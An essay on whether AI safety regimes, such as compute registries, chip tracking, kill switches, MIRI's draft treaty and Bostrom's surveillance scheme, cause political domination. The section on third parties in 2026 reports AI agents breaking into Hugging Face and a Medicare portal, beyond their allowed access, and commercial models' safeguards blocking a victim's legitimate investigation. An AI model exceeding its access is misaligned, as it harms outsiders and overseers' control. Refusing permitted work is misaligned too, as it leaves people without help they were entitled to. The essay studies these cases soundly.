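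Small probabilities are a harder case. People who throw a frisbee in a park impose a slight risk on everyone nearby without asking, and if that is domination, calling something domination is no longer much of an objection. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such cases may involve an element of domination, but that other considerations, such as the benefits of playing in parks, often outweigh it. Pettit likewise says that any degree of domination reduces freedom to some extent. But a defender of AI companies can give the same reply and argue that the benefits of AI outweigh the domination.

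Another part of their article suggests a better answer. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Maheshwari and Nyholm add that the system must not involve domination. Drivers impose far greater risks on one another than frisbee players do, but the same speed limits and licensing rules apply to everyone, and nearly everyone gains from the roads. On this view, the size of the risk matters less than whether the people exposed to it share in controlling it.

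We still need to know when a remote danger is worth worrying about. *Being Free, Feeling Free* (Laborde 2024) describes republican unfreedom as subjection to a risk of arbitrary interference, so probability matters. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) distinguishes how probable a harm is from how normal it would be. Roughly, a harm is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. People look for a fault when a well-maintained car's brakes fail, but they aren't puzzled when a drunk driver hits someone. This distinction is useful for AI because nobody has reliable probabilities for the worst accidents, but people can often tell whether an accident was the sort of thing to expect.

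### Third parties in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had been testing the agents' hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into the conduct of about 1,200 agents.

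Hugging Face was not a party to the test. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it didn't know who had attacked it. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI later added that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the owners. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

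The people affected therefore included a company, some of its customers and several strangers whose accounts were used. None of them had agreed to take part, and at first they could do little except clean up. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards couldn't tell a victim's investigation from an attack and blocked it, so it used a freely downloadable model instead. OpenAI has since brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives security teams access to its models, which helps, but that access is at OpenAI's discretion.

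In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Republicans can accept this. OpenAI had tried to isolate the test, and it did not choose the break-in. But it chose to run the test without the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure their full ability. That choice imposed a risk on outsiders, who had no say in it.

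The second case concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from government emails and text messages. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending got into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach.

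It did so by emailing a public address for reporting security flaws. Officials didn't notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of it only after nine days. So the government was responsible for some of the delay, though much less than OpenAI was.

Medicare's patients seem to have escaped harm. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, officials did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information. But Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the incident may have compromised three other government systems. Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Patients could not even complain, because they had no idea that anything had happened. The government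 plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

Neither incident was close to a catastrophe, so they are weak evidence for the premise that AI development exposes bystanders to grave risks. They are much better evidence about who controls the risk, because in both cases a company decided how much to impose on outsiders, and in Australia it also decided when to tell them. The incidents also make it harder for developers to claim they didn't know about the risk. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If the allegation is true, another such incident would be normal in Smith's sense, however low the chance that any single test goes wrong.

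### Liability instead of an overseer

Libertarians would avoid the need for an overseer by letting people take risks and making them pay for any damage they cause. By Pettit's tests, this approach has real advantages. An agency with inspectors has power over companies that have hurt nobody, whereas a court has to wait for somebody to bring a case, and the defendant can argue back under rules that apply to everyone.

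American states are already trying this against OpenAI. Florida sued in June over ChatGPT, and its claims include negligence and strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault (PPC Land, 2026). In November, California sued over the Hugging Face break-in, partly under its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. California is seeking civil penalties and any profits from the alleged violations.

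Both suits complicate the libertarian case, because the plaintiffs are state officials who choose whom to sue. In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson objects that California appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and this is a complaint about discriminatory power. California also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, and if somebody has to keep checking that the company obeys, they will be rather like an overseer.

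Liability also removes only one of the two conditions for arbitrary power. The developer loses its impunity, but it can still impose the risk at will if it is willing to pay. Maheshwari and Nyholm point out that risk-takers may still dominate people they have compensated. A libertarian can fairly reply that a high enough price is an external control, since it works on greedy companies as well as kind ones. This seems right for moderate harms, because a company that expects to pay in full for every break-in has a strong reason to prevent them.

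Liability doesn't work when the harm is greater than anything the company could pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is at most $1 billion, or 1% of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount that insurers could cover. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has suggested that courts could address this by awarding extra damages in smaller accidents that came close to being enormous ones. The idea is promising, but it depends on smaller accidents happening first and on courts being able to recognise which ones came close.

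Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, asks what we owe to people who suffer severe harm, through no fault of their own, from risky activities that benefit society. Any answer depends on there being someone left to compensate and on the victims knowing what happened. In the Medicare case, they knew only because OpenAI searched its own records and wrote an email. A liability system that worked for AI would therefore already include a small safety regime, with at least a duty to report incidents and probably someone with the authority to check that companies were reporting them.

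The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick saw part of the problem in 1974. He thought that compensation could justify some risky acts, but that others frighten everyone, including people who are never hurt and so never compensated. He took this fear as a reason to prohibit those acts outright.

### The vulnerable world and the semi-anarchic default

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has generalised the worry that some harms are too large to sort out afterwards. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

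The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States have limited means of preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has limited means of global governance. It cannot reliably make states cooperate, even when their survival is at stake.
- People have diverse motives. Many act for their own advantage, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

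This is a description of the present world, which has plenty of police and treaties. "Semi-anarchic" means only that they leave gaps. The hypothesis doesn't say that a civilisation-destroying technology already exists, or that AI will be one. Bostrom doesn't even claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He does say that making a vulnerable world safe in general would take far stronger policing and global governance, but not that governments should therefore build them whatever the cost. (His best-known illustration of such policing involves watching everyone all the time, which has obvious dangers of its own.)

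Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Even with no government, people in that world would be about as dominated as people could be, because everyone's life would depend on the restraint of every neighbour.

His other examples don't involve domination. In one, millions of people each contribute a little to a much worse version of global warming. None of them can choose the disaster, and they have no common plan, so by Lovett and Pettit's standards they are not a capable team and dominate nobody. In another, a scientific experiment destroys the world in a way that nobody could have foreseen. The scientists didn't voluntarily impose that risk, so they didn't dominate anyone either. Preventing these two disasters would save lives but would not reduce domination. If Bostrom is right, his argument supports AI safety regimes mainly as a way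 to protect survival, and only partly as a way to protect freedom.

### Deudney's middle way

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that anarchy and an all-powerful world government are not the only options, though Bostrom's hypothesis can seem to leave no others. He reads the republican tradition, from ancient city-states to the nuclear age, as a theory of how people can be secure. Anarchy threatens their security because nothing restrains them from attacking one another, and hierarchy threatens it because an unrestrained ruler controls everyone else. Republics try to avoid both through mutual restraint, which Deudney calls *negarchy*.

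He argues that how much anarchy people can survive depends on how quickly and how badly they can hurt one another. Neighbours in a town can kill each other overnight, so they need a government. Eighteenth-century European states could survive without a common authority because their armies were slow and mountains separated them. Nuclear missiles removed that protection and put states in roughly the same position as neighbours in a town. Any AI system that lets its owner do serious damage at a distance arguably has the same effect.

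Deudney's historical model is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states agreed not to make war on one another and set up a central government, but they divided its powers and kept their own militias so that it could not easily crush them. For nuclear weapons, he likewise favours arms control, in which states limit their own arsenals and let others verify the limits, over a world government that holds all the weapons. An equivalent for AI would be an agreement between the United States and China to inspect each other's largest training runs, so that neither had to submit to the other's rule or trust its goodwill.

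The American example also shows that an agreement between governments does not ensure that either will treat its own researchers or citizens well. The union protected the states from one another while millions of people inside them were slaves, and it broke apart over slavery. Mutual restraint also favours parties that have AI projects they can offer to limit. Australia has no leading AI laboratory, so it cannot offer to limit its own tests in return for limits on OpenAI's. And inspections between states do little about individuals, who would be the main danger in a world of household bombs.

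### Weighing one danger against the other

If people face domination both with and without a regime, we need a way to compare the two. Under Frank Lovett's theory of justice, the goal is to minimise total domination. Pettit's eyeball test suggests a different goal, which is to give everyone at least enough protection. These goals can favour different choices. Suppose each person's domination is rated from 0 to 10, and everyone scores 2 without a regime because a few laboratories impose risks on them. With a regime, 99 people in every 100 score 1, but the other, a foreign-born researcher whom officials can shut out of her profession at will, scores 9.

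The regime lowers the total domination score for every 100 people from 200 to 108, so anyone minimising total domination should choose it. But if nobody should score more than 5, only having no regime meets the standard. In this case the minimum standard seems to give the better answer. Adding up scores lets small gains for a majority outweigh one person's subjection, which is what republicans objected to in the racist county.

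If the laboratories were more dangerous, so that everyone scored 6 without a regime, nobody would have enough protection. With a regime, 99 people in 100 would have enough. The minimum standard can't be met in either case, so its defenders would have to say whether protecting the 99 justifies what happens to the researcher, or look for a regime that lets her appeal to a court.

The first method fails in the case of extinction. Dead people are not dominated, so a disaster that killed everyone would reduce total domination to zero. Lovett could reply that the aim is for people to live without domination, not merely for domination to be absent. But counting the number of people who live without domination also gives us a reason to create more people, which is a strange implication for a theory of freedom. It is simpler to treat survival as a separate value. Maheshwari and Nyholm give this some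 support by accepting that risks to babies and animals can be wrong for reasons unrelated to republican freedom, such as a failure of care.

Survival can't have absolute priority either. If it did, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk of extinction would justify any tyranny that achieved it. An unbreakable tyranny would also be a permanent disaster, so the permanence of extinction isn't enough to give survival absolute priority.

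Despite these disagreements, the three approaches often favour the same design. A small number of developers hold the power that most needs checking, and billions of people are exposed to it. Requiring OpenAI to report a breach to those affected within three days, and having an independent body check its logs, would have limited its power over Australians without giving any official power over its users. Such a regime could reduce total domination, leave nobody below a decent minimum and make disasters a little less likely. The hard cases are regimes that must also govern everyone who owns a chip or uses an AI system.

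## Do compute registries and chip controls dominate?

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. They are expensive and hard to hide, and only a few companies can make them, so governments can track them far more easily than ideas or software. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that control of computing power, or *compute*, could help governments see who is developing AI, steer chips towards some users and away from others, and enforce rules, for instance by withholding chips from anyone who breaks them.

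For republicans, knowing who owns chips is very different from being able to withhold them. An official who knows that a company owns 10,000 chips still needs a court or the police to take them away, but one who can stop the chips herself can act alone.

### How a registry would work

No country appears to run a full compute registry, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes one in detail. The registry is part of a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Most of the registry would also work within a single country.

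The first duty arises from owning any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government has 120 days to find these clusters within its borders, move them to declared facilities and register them with an international technical body. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. Governments must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any chips move. Broken chips stay on the register until officials certify their destruction.

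The second duty applies when chips are used. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. A government has to report any run of more than 10²² operations before it starts, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. Inspectors have access to the facilities, and a government that suspects another of hiding chips can request an inspection at short notice.

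The draft goes beyond a registry because it also requires inspectors' written approval for runs above 10²² operations and bans runs above 10²⁴. Under a plain registry, owners and developers would only have to file returns. Inspectors would check these against chipmakers' sales records and electricity use, and a court would fine anyone who filed a false one.

Whom a compute registry covers depends on its reporting threshold. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report the existence and location of any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100 chips running at their usual speed. A registry with that threshold would cover a few giant companies, while one with MIRI's threshold of 16 chips would also cover many start-ups and university departments. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and it remains the closest the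 United States has come to a national chip registry.

### The law in December 2026

The compute thresholds now in law apply to models, not chips. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

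The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, which publishes a list of such models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model. But none of these laws requires a developer to get permission before it starts training.

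Chips themselves come under American export controls. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Washington still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of the next generation of chips, called Blackwell, to China for at least 18 months.
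- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of the machines that make chips.

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) calls the Senate Banking chair's support for the measures significant, but Congress had not yet passed them.

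### Does a registry dominate anyone?

A simple registry with a high threshold set by the legislature gives officials little power that needs checking, because they can't take a chip or stop a training run. They have to persuade a court to fine an owner. The threshold is a number, so two companies with the same cluster have the same duty, whatever officials think of them. An owner who disputes a fine can keep using the chips in the meantime.

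Having to register a data centre is a small interference, but owning one isn't a basic liberty in its own right, because people could hardly all do it at once. Registering one seems comparable to registering a car.

Defenders of chip controls emphasize how few people they burden. MIRI's researchers put the number of models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations at 50 to 100 in mid-2025, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would cover far fewer. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* defends the bill of that name on similar grounds, arguing that it keeps burdens on companies low and lets chipmakers choose how to check where chips are. This argument seems right for a plain registry. General rules that apply to a few rich companies, which can afford lawyers, are about the least dominating kind of regulation.

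Inspections are the weak point, because somebody has to decide whom to inspect. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which would give smugglers time to move chips before the auditors came. She wants inspections to be random or at very short notice. Random ones are better from a republican point of view, because officials who pick the sites themselves can use surprise visits to harass critics. Choosing sites by lottery lets officials surprise smugglers without being able to single anyone out.

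Who can change the threshold also matters. In California, a state department recommends changes every year and the legislature decides. In Europe, the Commission itself can amend the threshold, although the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object. Neither arrangement lets the people who run the registry change the threshold on their own.

### Customer checks and location checks

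A registry of chip owners would miss anyone who rents chips. If a developer trained a large model on a cloud company's chips, the registry would list only the cloud company. The obvious next step is to require cloud companies to identify their customers and report very large jobs, which the Commerce Department proposed for foreign customers in January 2024. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the department's new rules on remote access to chips particularly affect businesses in Malaysia and Singapore.

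Customer checks make a company the gatekeeper. It may face a penalty for accepting a bad customer but loses only a sale by turning away a good one, so it has reason to refuse anyone who looks doubtful. A refused customer can try another provider, which helps if the first one made a mistake but not if they all use the same list. A researcher who gets no reply to her application may not know whether to complain to the company or the government.

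*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) goes further and proposes recording what AI companies' chips are doing. Each company would log all the computing it used, along with the type of work, the user and the model. Auditors would check the log, and the company would publish totals. In one example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut research on new capabilities from 66% of its computing to 20%. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. The published totals would reveal little about anyone except the company, but the log would be much more sensitive for an auditor to hold because it would contain a record for each user.

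Other proposals would track chips after they are sold. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026) sorts the methods into three groups. Roughly, in asset-reported methods the chip reports its own position, in topology-based methods investigators infer the position from the network around the chip, and in delay-based methods a server at a known location times the chip's replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within a millisecond of the server's request must be less than about 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows.

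Nvidia already does something like this. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software locates chips using server data and signal delays, and covers more than 100,000 of them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best and notes that Nvidia hasn't set a start date.

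A check that can only place a chip within 20 miles can distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, though not always Malaysia from Singapore. This imprecision helps avoid domination, because the check can still catch most smuggling to another continent while giving officials very little other information about the owner.

Such checks are meant to solve a real problem. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors in a Shenzhen market openly selling H100s that American rules were meant to keep out of China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of diversion, but in December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

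The industry has also disputed whether the checks can work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster says representatives of Nvidia, an association member, told him privately that of course they could do it. The bill has become more flexible. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) required location verification within 180 days. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year and lets it choose on-site audits instead.

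### Chips that need permission to run

A chip that reports its location can't stop its owner from using it, but engineers could also build chips that stop working unless somebody renews their licence. In their notes on deterring countries from leaving the treaty, Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would shut chips down without continued approval from several governments. They leave these locks out of the draft itself, and none of the laws in force or bills before Congress requires them.

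Suppose the director of an agency resents a laboratory that has criticised her. If the agency only keeps a registry, she can question the laboratory's filings and ask a court to fine it, but the laboratory keeps working while the judge decides. If the laboratory's chips need a licence from her every month, she can stop them by not signing the renewal. The laboratory can sue and may win three months later, but by then its customers will have gone elsewhere. She might not have to explain herself, because a malicious delay looks much like a backlog.

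A duty to report differs in kind from a power to switch off. Once an owner has filed her return, she needs nothing more from anyone until the next one is due, and officials who want to stop her have to act and give reasons. But if her chip works only while its licence is renewed, she depends on their continued approval, and they can stop her by doing nothing. In Pettit's terms she then has a doorkeeper, even if the agency has renewed every licence on time for 20 years.

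A registry does make interference easier, because the police can use it to find chip owners. Whether that is harmless or threatening could depend on the country. In a country with independent courts, the police would still need a warrant. Where they can seize whatever they like, a list of owners may be nearly as dangerous as a switch.

Licence-dependent chips do much worse than a registry on the five questions for safety regimes. Whoever issues the licences can single out one owner, or even one machine, without affecting others. Leaving is difficult because so few companies make advanced chips, and owners can't remove the lock from chips they have already bought. Whoever sets the terms of renewal is in effect setting the terms on which people may use AI, so the public would need firm control over who that is. There may be an outside check, but it and any appeal usually come after the chips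 have stopped working.

Requiring several governments to agree protects a chip owner if they must agree to shut her chips down, but makes her more vulnerable if they must agree to keep them running. Suppose two governments each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding against her. If the chips need both approvals to keep running, either government can stop them alone, and the chance that they wrongly stop is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. If the chips keep running unless both governments order a shutdown, neither can stop them alone, and the chance falls to 0.05², or 0.25%. Under the locks in MIRI's notes, chips need every approval to keep running.

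Outsiders could also take control of the switches. Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* draws a comparison with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to listen. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip. The comparison is unfair to a system that only times signals, but it is a good objection to a licence lock, because anyone who stole the keys could switch off other people's data centres without answering to anyone.

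The Chip Security Act doesn't require such a lock. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars anyone from construing the law as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a certain area.) On that wording, a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily. People worried about this power should want the law to prohibit these mechanisms.

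The best argument for a switch is speed, since a fine issued months later would not stop an AI system that was attacking hospitals from a data centre. That is a reason to allow emergency orders that a court then reviews, rather than to make every owner ask for permission every month.

### The shrinking threshold

The case for a registry depends on dangerous systems needing so many chips that only a few companies have to report. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after *t* years. MIRI's draft uses an older estimate of threefold. The last column below shows how long those operations would take, at the sixfold rate, on 16 H100s running at full capacity, the largest cluster that could go unregistered under MIRI's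 draft.

| Years from now | Operations needed, at threefold a year | Operations needed, at sixfold a year | Time on 16 H100s, at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 200 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 33 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 11 months |

No real cluster runs at full capacity all the time, so the last figure might be closer to two years. Small users would also gain less if some improvements work only in very large training runs. Even so, within three years an unregistered owner with half a million dollars' worth of chips could be close to achieving what today takes one of the largest training runs in the world.

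The laws' thresholds may already be out of date. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's threshold alone would miss these models, including some that were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

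The day after Kaplan's statement, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. A commenter replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more compute. That is some comfort, but models as strong as today's strongest will be ordinary next year.

凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the company has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers since June, although it expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. At a rate of sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress, after which someone has to cut the threshold again.

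A regime that keeps lowering its compute threshold will reach smaller and smaller users. MIRI's researchers expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. To prevent this, they would ban research that makes AI training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and they would verify the ban partly by interviewing researchers. This would keep the registry small, but only by giving the state power over what some scientists may study. That power affects basic liberties of speech and work much more directly than counting chips does.

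The other way to deal with a fixed threshold is to let officials regulate models that fall below it. The European Commission can already designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission has discretion here, but it must apply published criteria, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. A regulator who could designate any model without giving reasons would come much closer to dominating developers.

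Lawmakers could also use a trigger other than compute, such as a developer's revenue. Revenue doesn't shrink when algorithms improve, so California's $500 million threshold will continue to cover the same large companies, though it will still miss a small company with a dangerous model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories set common limits on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pretraining loss is closer to capability than a count of operations is, but it doesn't reflect what the model learns in the later stage of training. The limits would also be the laboratories' own commitments rather than external control.

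Critics object that registries build the means for wider control. Lovett and Pettit would weigh a power that the state doesn't have yet by how likely the state is to acquire it, and here the likelihood isn't small. Officials who have promised to keep track of a dangerous capability will have a new reason every year to lower the threshold and extend the list, and each extension will be easier because the list, the inspectors and the forms already exist. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers for authoritarian purposes, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. A threshold that only a legislature can lower would be one such safeguard, though it would be out of date more often.

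### People abroad

American chip controls mostly bind people who have no vote in the United States. On Pettit's account, power over chips that foreigners already own is more troubling than a refusal to sell them any, and the Chip Security Act would apply to chips after they are sold. The committee's text covers chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. A company in Kuala Lumpur that sold its servers to another company in the same city would therefore be selling goods subject to an American security requirement.

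Chipmaking machines are another example. Under the MATCH Act, as Faisal describes it, the Dutch company ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines that are already in China and have Chinese owners. Complicated machines eventually stop working if nobody may repair them, so control over servicing has a similar effect to a licence-dependent chip, but it works more slowly and needs no lock inside the machine.

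Foreigners aren't equally exposed. Negotiators softened an earlier version of the bill that would have banned such servicing outright. Partner countries would have 150 days to bring their own export controls into line, on the assumption that their governments will negotiate. The Netherlands and Japan can bargain because they make equipment that the United States needs. A start-up in Nairobi that wants to rent a few hundred chips depends on whatever the United States decides.

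Companies also hold some of this power. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that foreign neoclouds will have to prove where their chips are, and that Nvidia's new head of compliance will report to Huang and the board. This may make Nvidia stricter, but the check is internal. A cloud provider in Singapore that lost its supply because of a false location reading would have to appeal to the company that took the reading. It could be worse off than an American firm in a dispute with a regulator, because the American firm can go to court.

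Case-by-case licensing gives foreign buyers reason to please whoever signs the licences. A published rule that treats every company in a given country alike would instead tell them where they stand. A defender of export controls can say that the controls also protect these foreigners from AI-assisted attacks, and that the United States has no duty to arm its rivals. These are fair reasons to restrict sales, but they don't explain why officials should decide case by case. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, which would check the officials but give foreign buyers no part in the decision.

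### A treaty that is hard to leave

Export controls leave other countries free to make their own chips, but MIRI's treaty would not. The treaty has no end date and aims to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at every mental task.

A country can withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that time, it must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently disable them. After it leaves, other countries may still take "protective actions" against it if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. The draft treats these actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres, as a last resort. Countries that never joined would also have no access to large clusters and would face the same threat of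 force.

A country that leaves the organisation is still bound by the ban. People can't escape laws against murder by moving either, and republicans don't think they should be able to. If MIRI is right that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, a ban on building one takes away no basic liberty. But a right to leave is meant to give people a way out when rulers govern badly, and if they have no way out, the other checks have to be stronger.

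In MIRI's draft, those checks belong mainly to the United States and China. The two countries form an Executive Council, which appoints the head of the technical body, sets policy and can amend the treaty. Both have to agree before the Council acts, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. This protects each from the other, much as Deudney's mutual restraint is supposed to, but it does little for everyone else. Other member countries can recommend amendments, but the Council doesn't have to adopt them, and the amendments it does adopt take effect without the other members' consent. The Council can choose to admit new members.

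Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. Without a halt, they argue, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. If they are right, two governments that check each other are a great improvement. But this is an argument for a halt, not for this particular council. The draft keeps the Council small so that it can act quickly, which matters if a rogue project is months from success. Speed matters much less when deciding whether to amend the treaty, and other countries could vote on amendments without putting anyone in danger.

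The accountability gap is widest when a Council member uses force. Suppose the United States bombs a data centre in a third country and the evidence turns out to be bad. The third country can complain, and the treaty requires the Council to review every such attack. But the Council acts only by consensus, so on a plain reading the United States, as a member, could block any finding against itself. The company that owned the data centre is in an even weaker position, because only governments can use the treaty's dispute procedure.

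## Does pervasive monitoring dominate people even if no one abuses it?

A compute registry works only while dangerous projects need buildings full of chips. If someone could do as much damage with a home computer or a kitchen laboratory, officials would have to watch people instead. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines what such monitoring might involve if technology made mass destruction easy. His regime is about as complete as monitoring could be, so it is a good test of whether being watched is enough to make people unfree.

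### The High-tech Panopticon

In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the Panopticon, in which a guard could see into any cell without the prisoners knowing when he was looking. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, covered in cameras and microphones. (He chose the Orwellian name on purpose.) People may take it off only where there are enough other sensors, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The system works like this:

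1. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
2. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens.
3. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag and ask for an explanation or a better view.
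4. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
5. The police may arrest or otherwise penalise a wearer who ignores repeated warnings to stop.

Bostrom includes several safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Human supervisors and AI systems watch the officers for abuse. In one variant, the software sends an anonymised feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves a closer look.

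These safeguards restrain the officers but not whoever decides what counts as suspicious. Bostrom also doesn't mention anyone a wearer could appeal to. He says the details are only for illustration, so it would be unfair to fault him for these gaps, but anyone who wanted to build the system would have to fill them.

Bostrom doesn't recommend building a system of pervasive monitoring. He writes that his paper doesn't judge the overall balance of the arguments, and that he says little about the dangers of surveillance because they are already well known. But he warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views.

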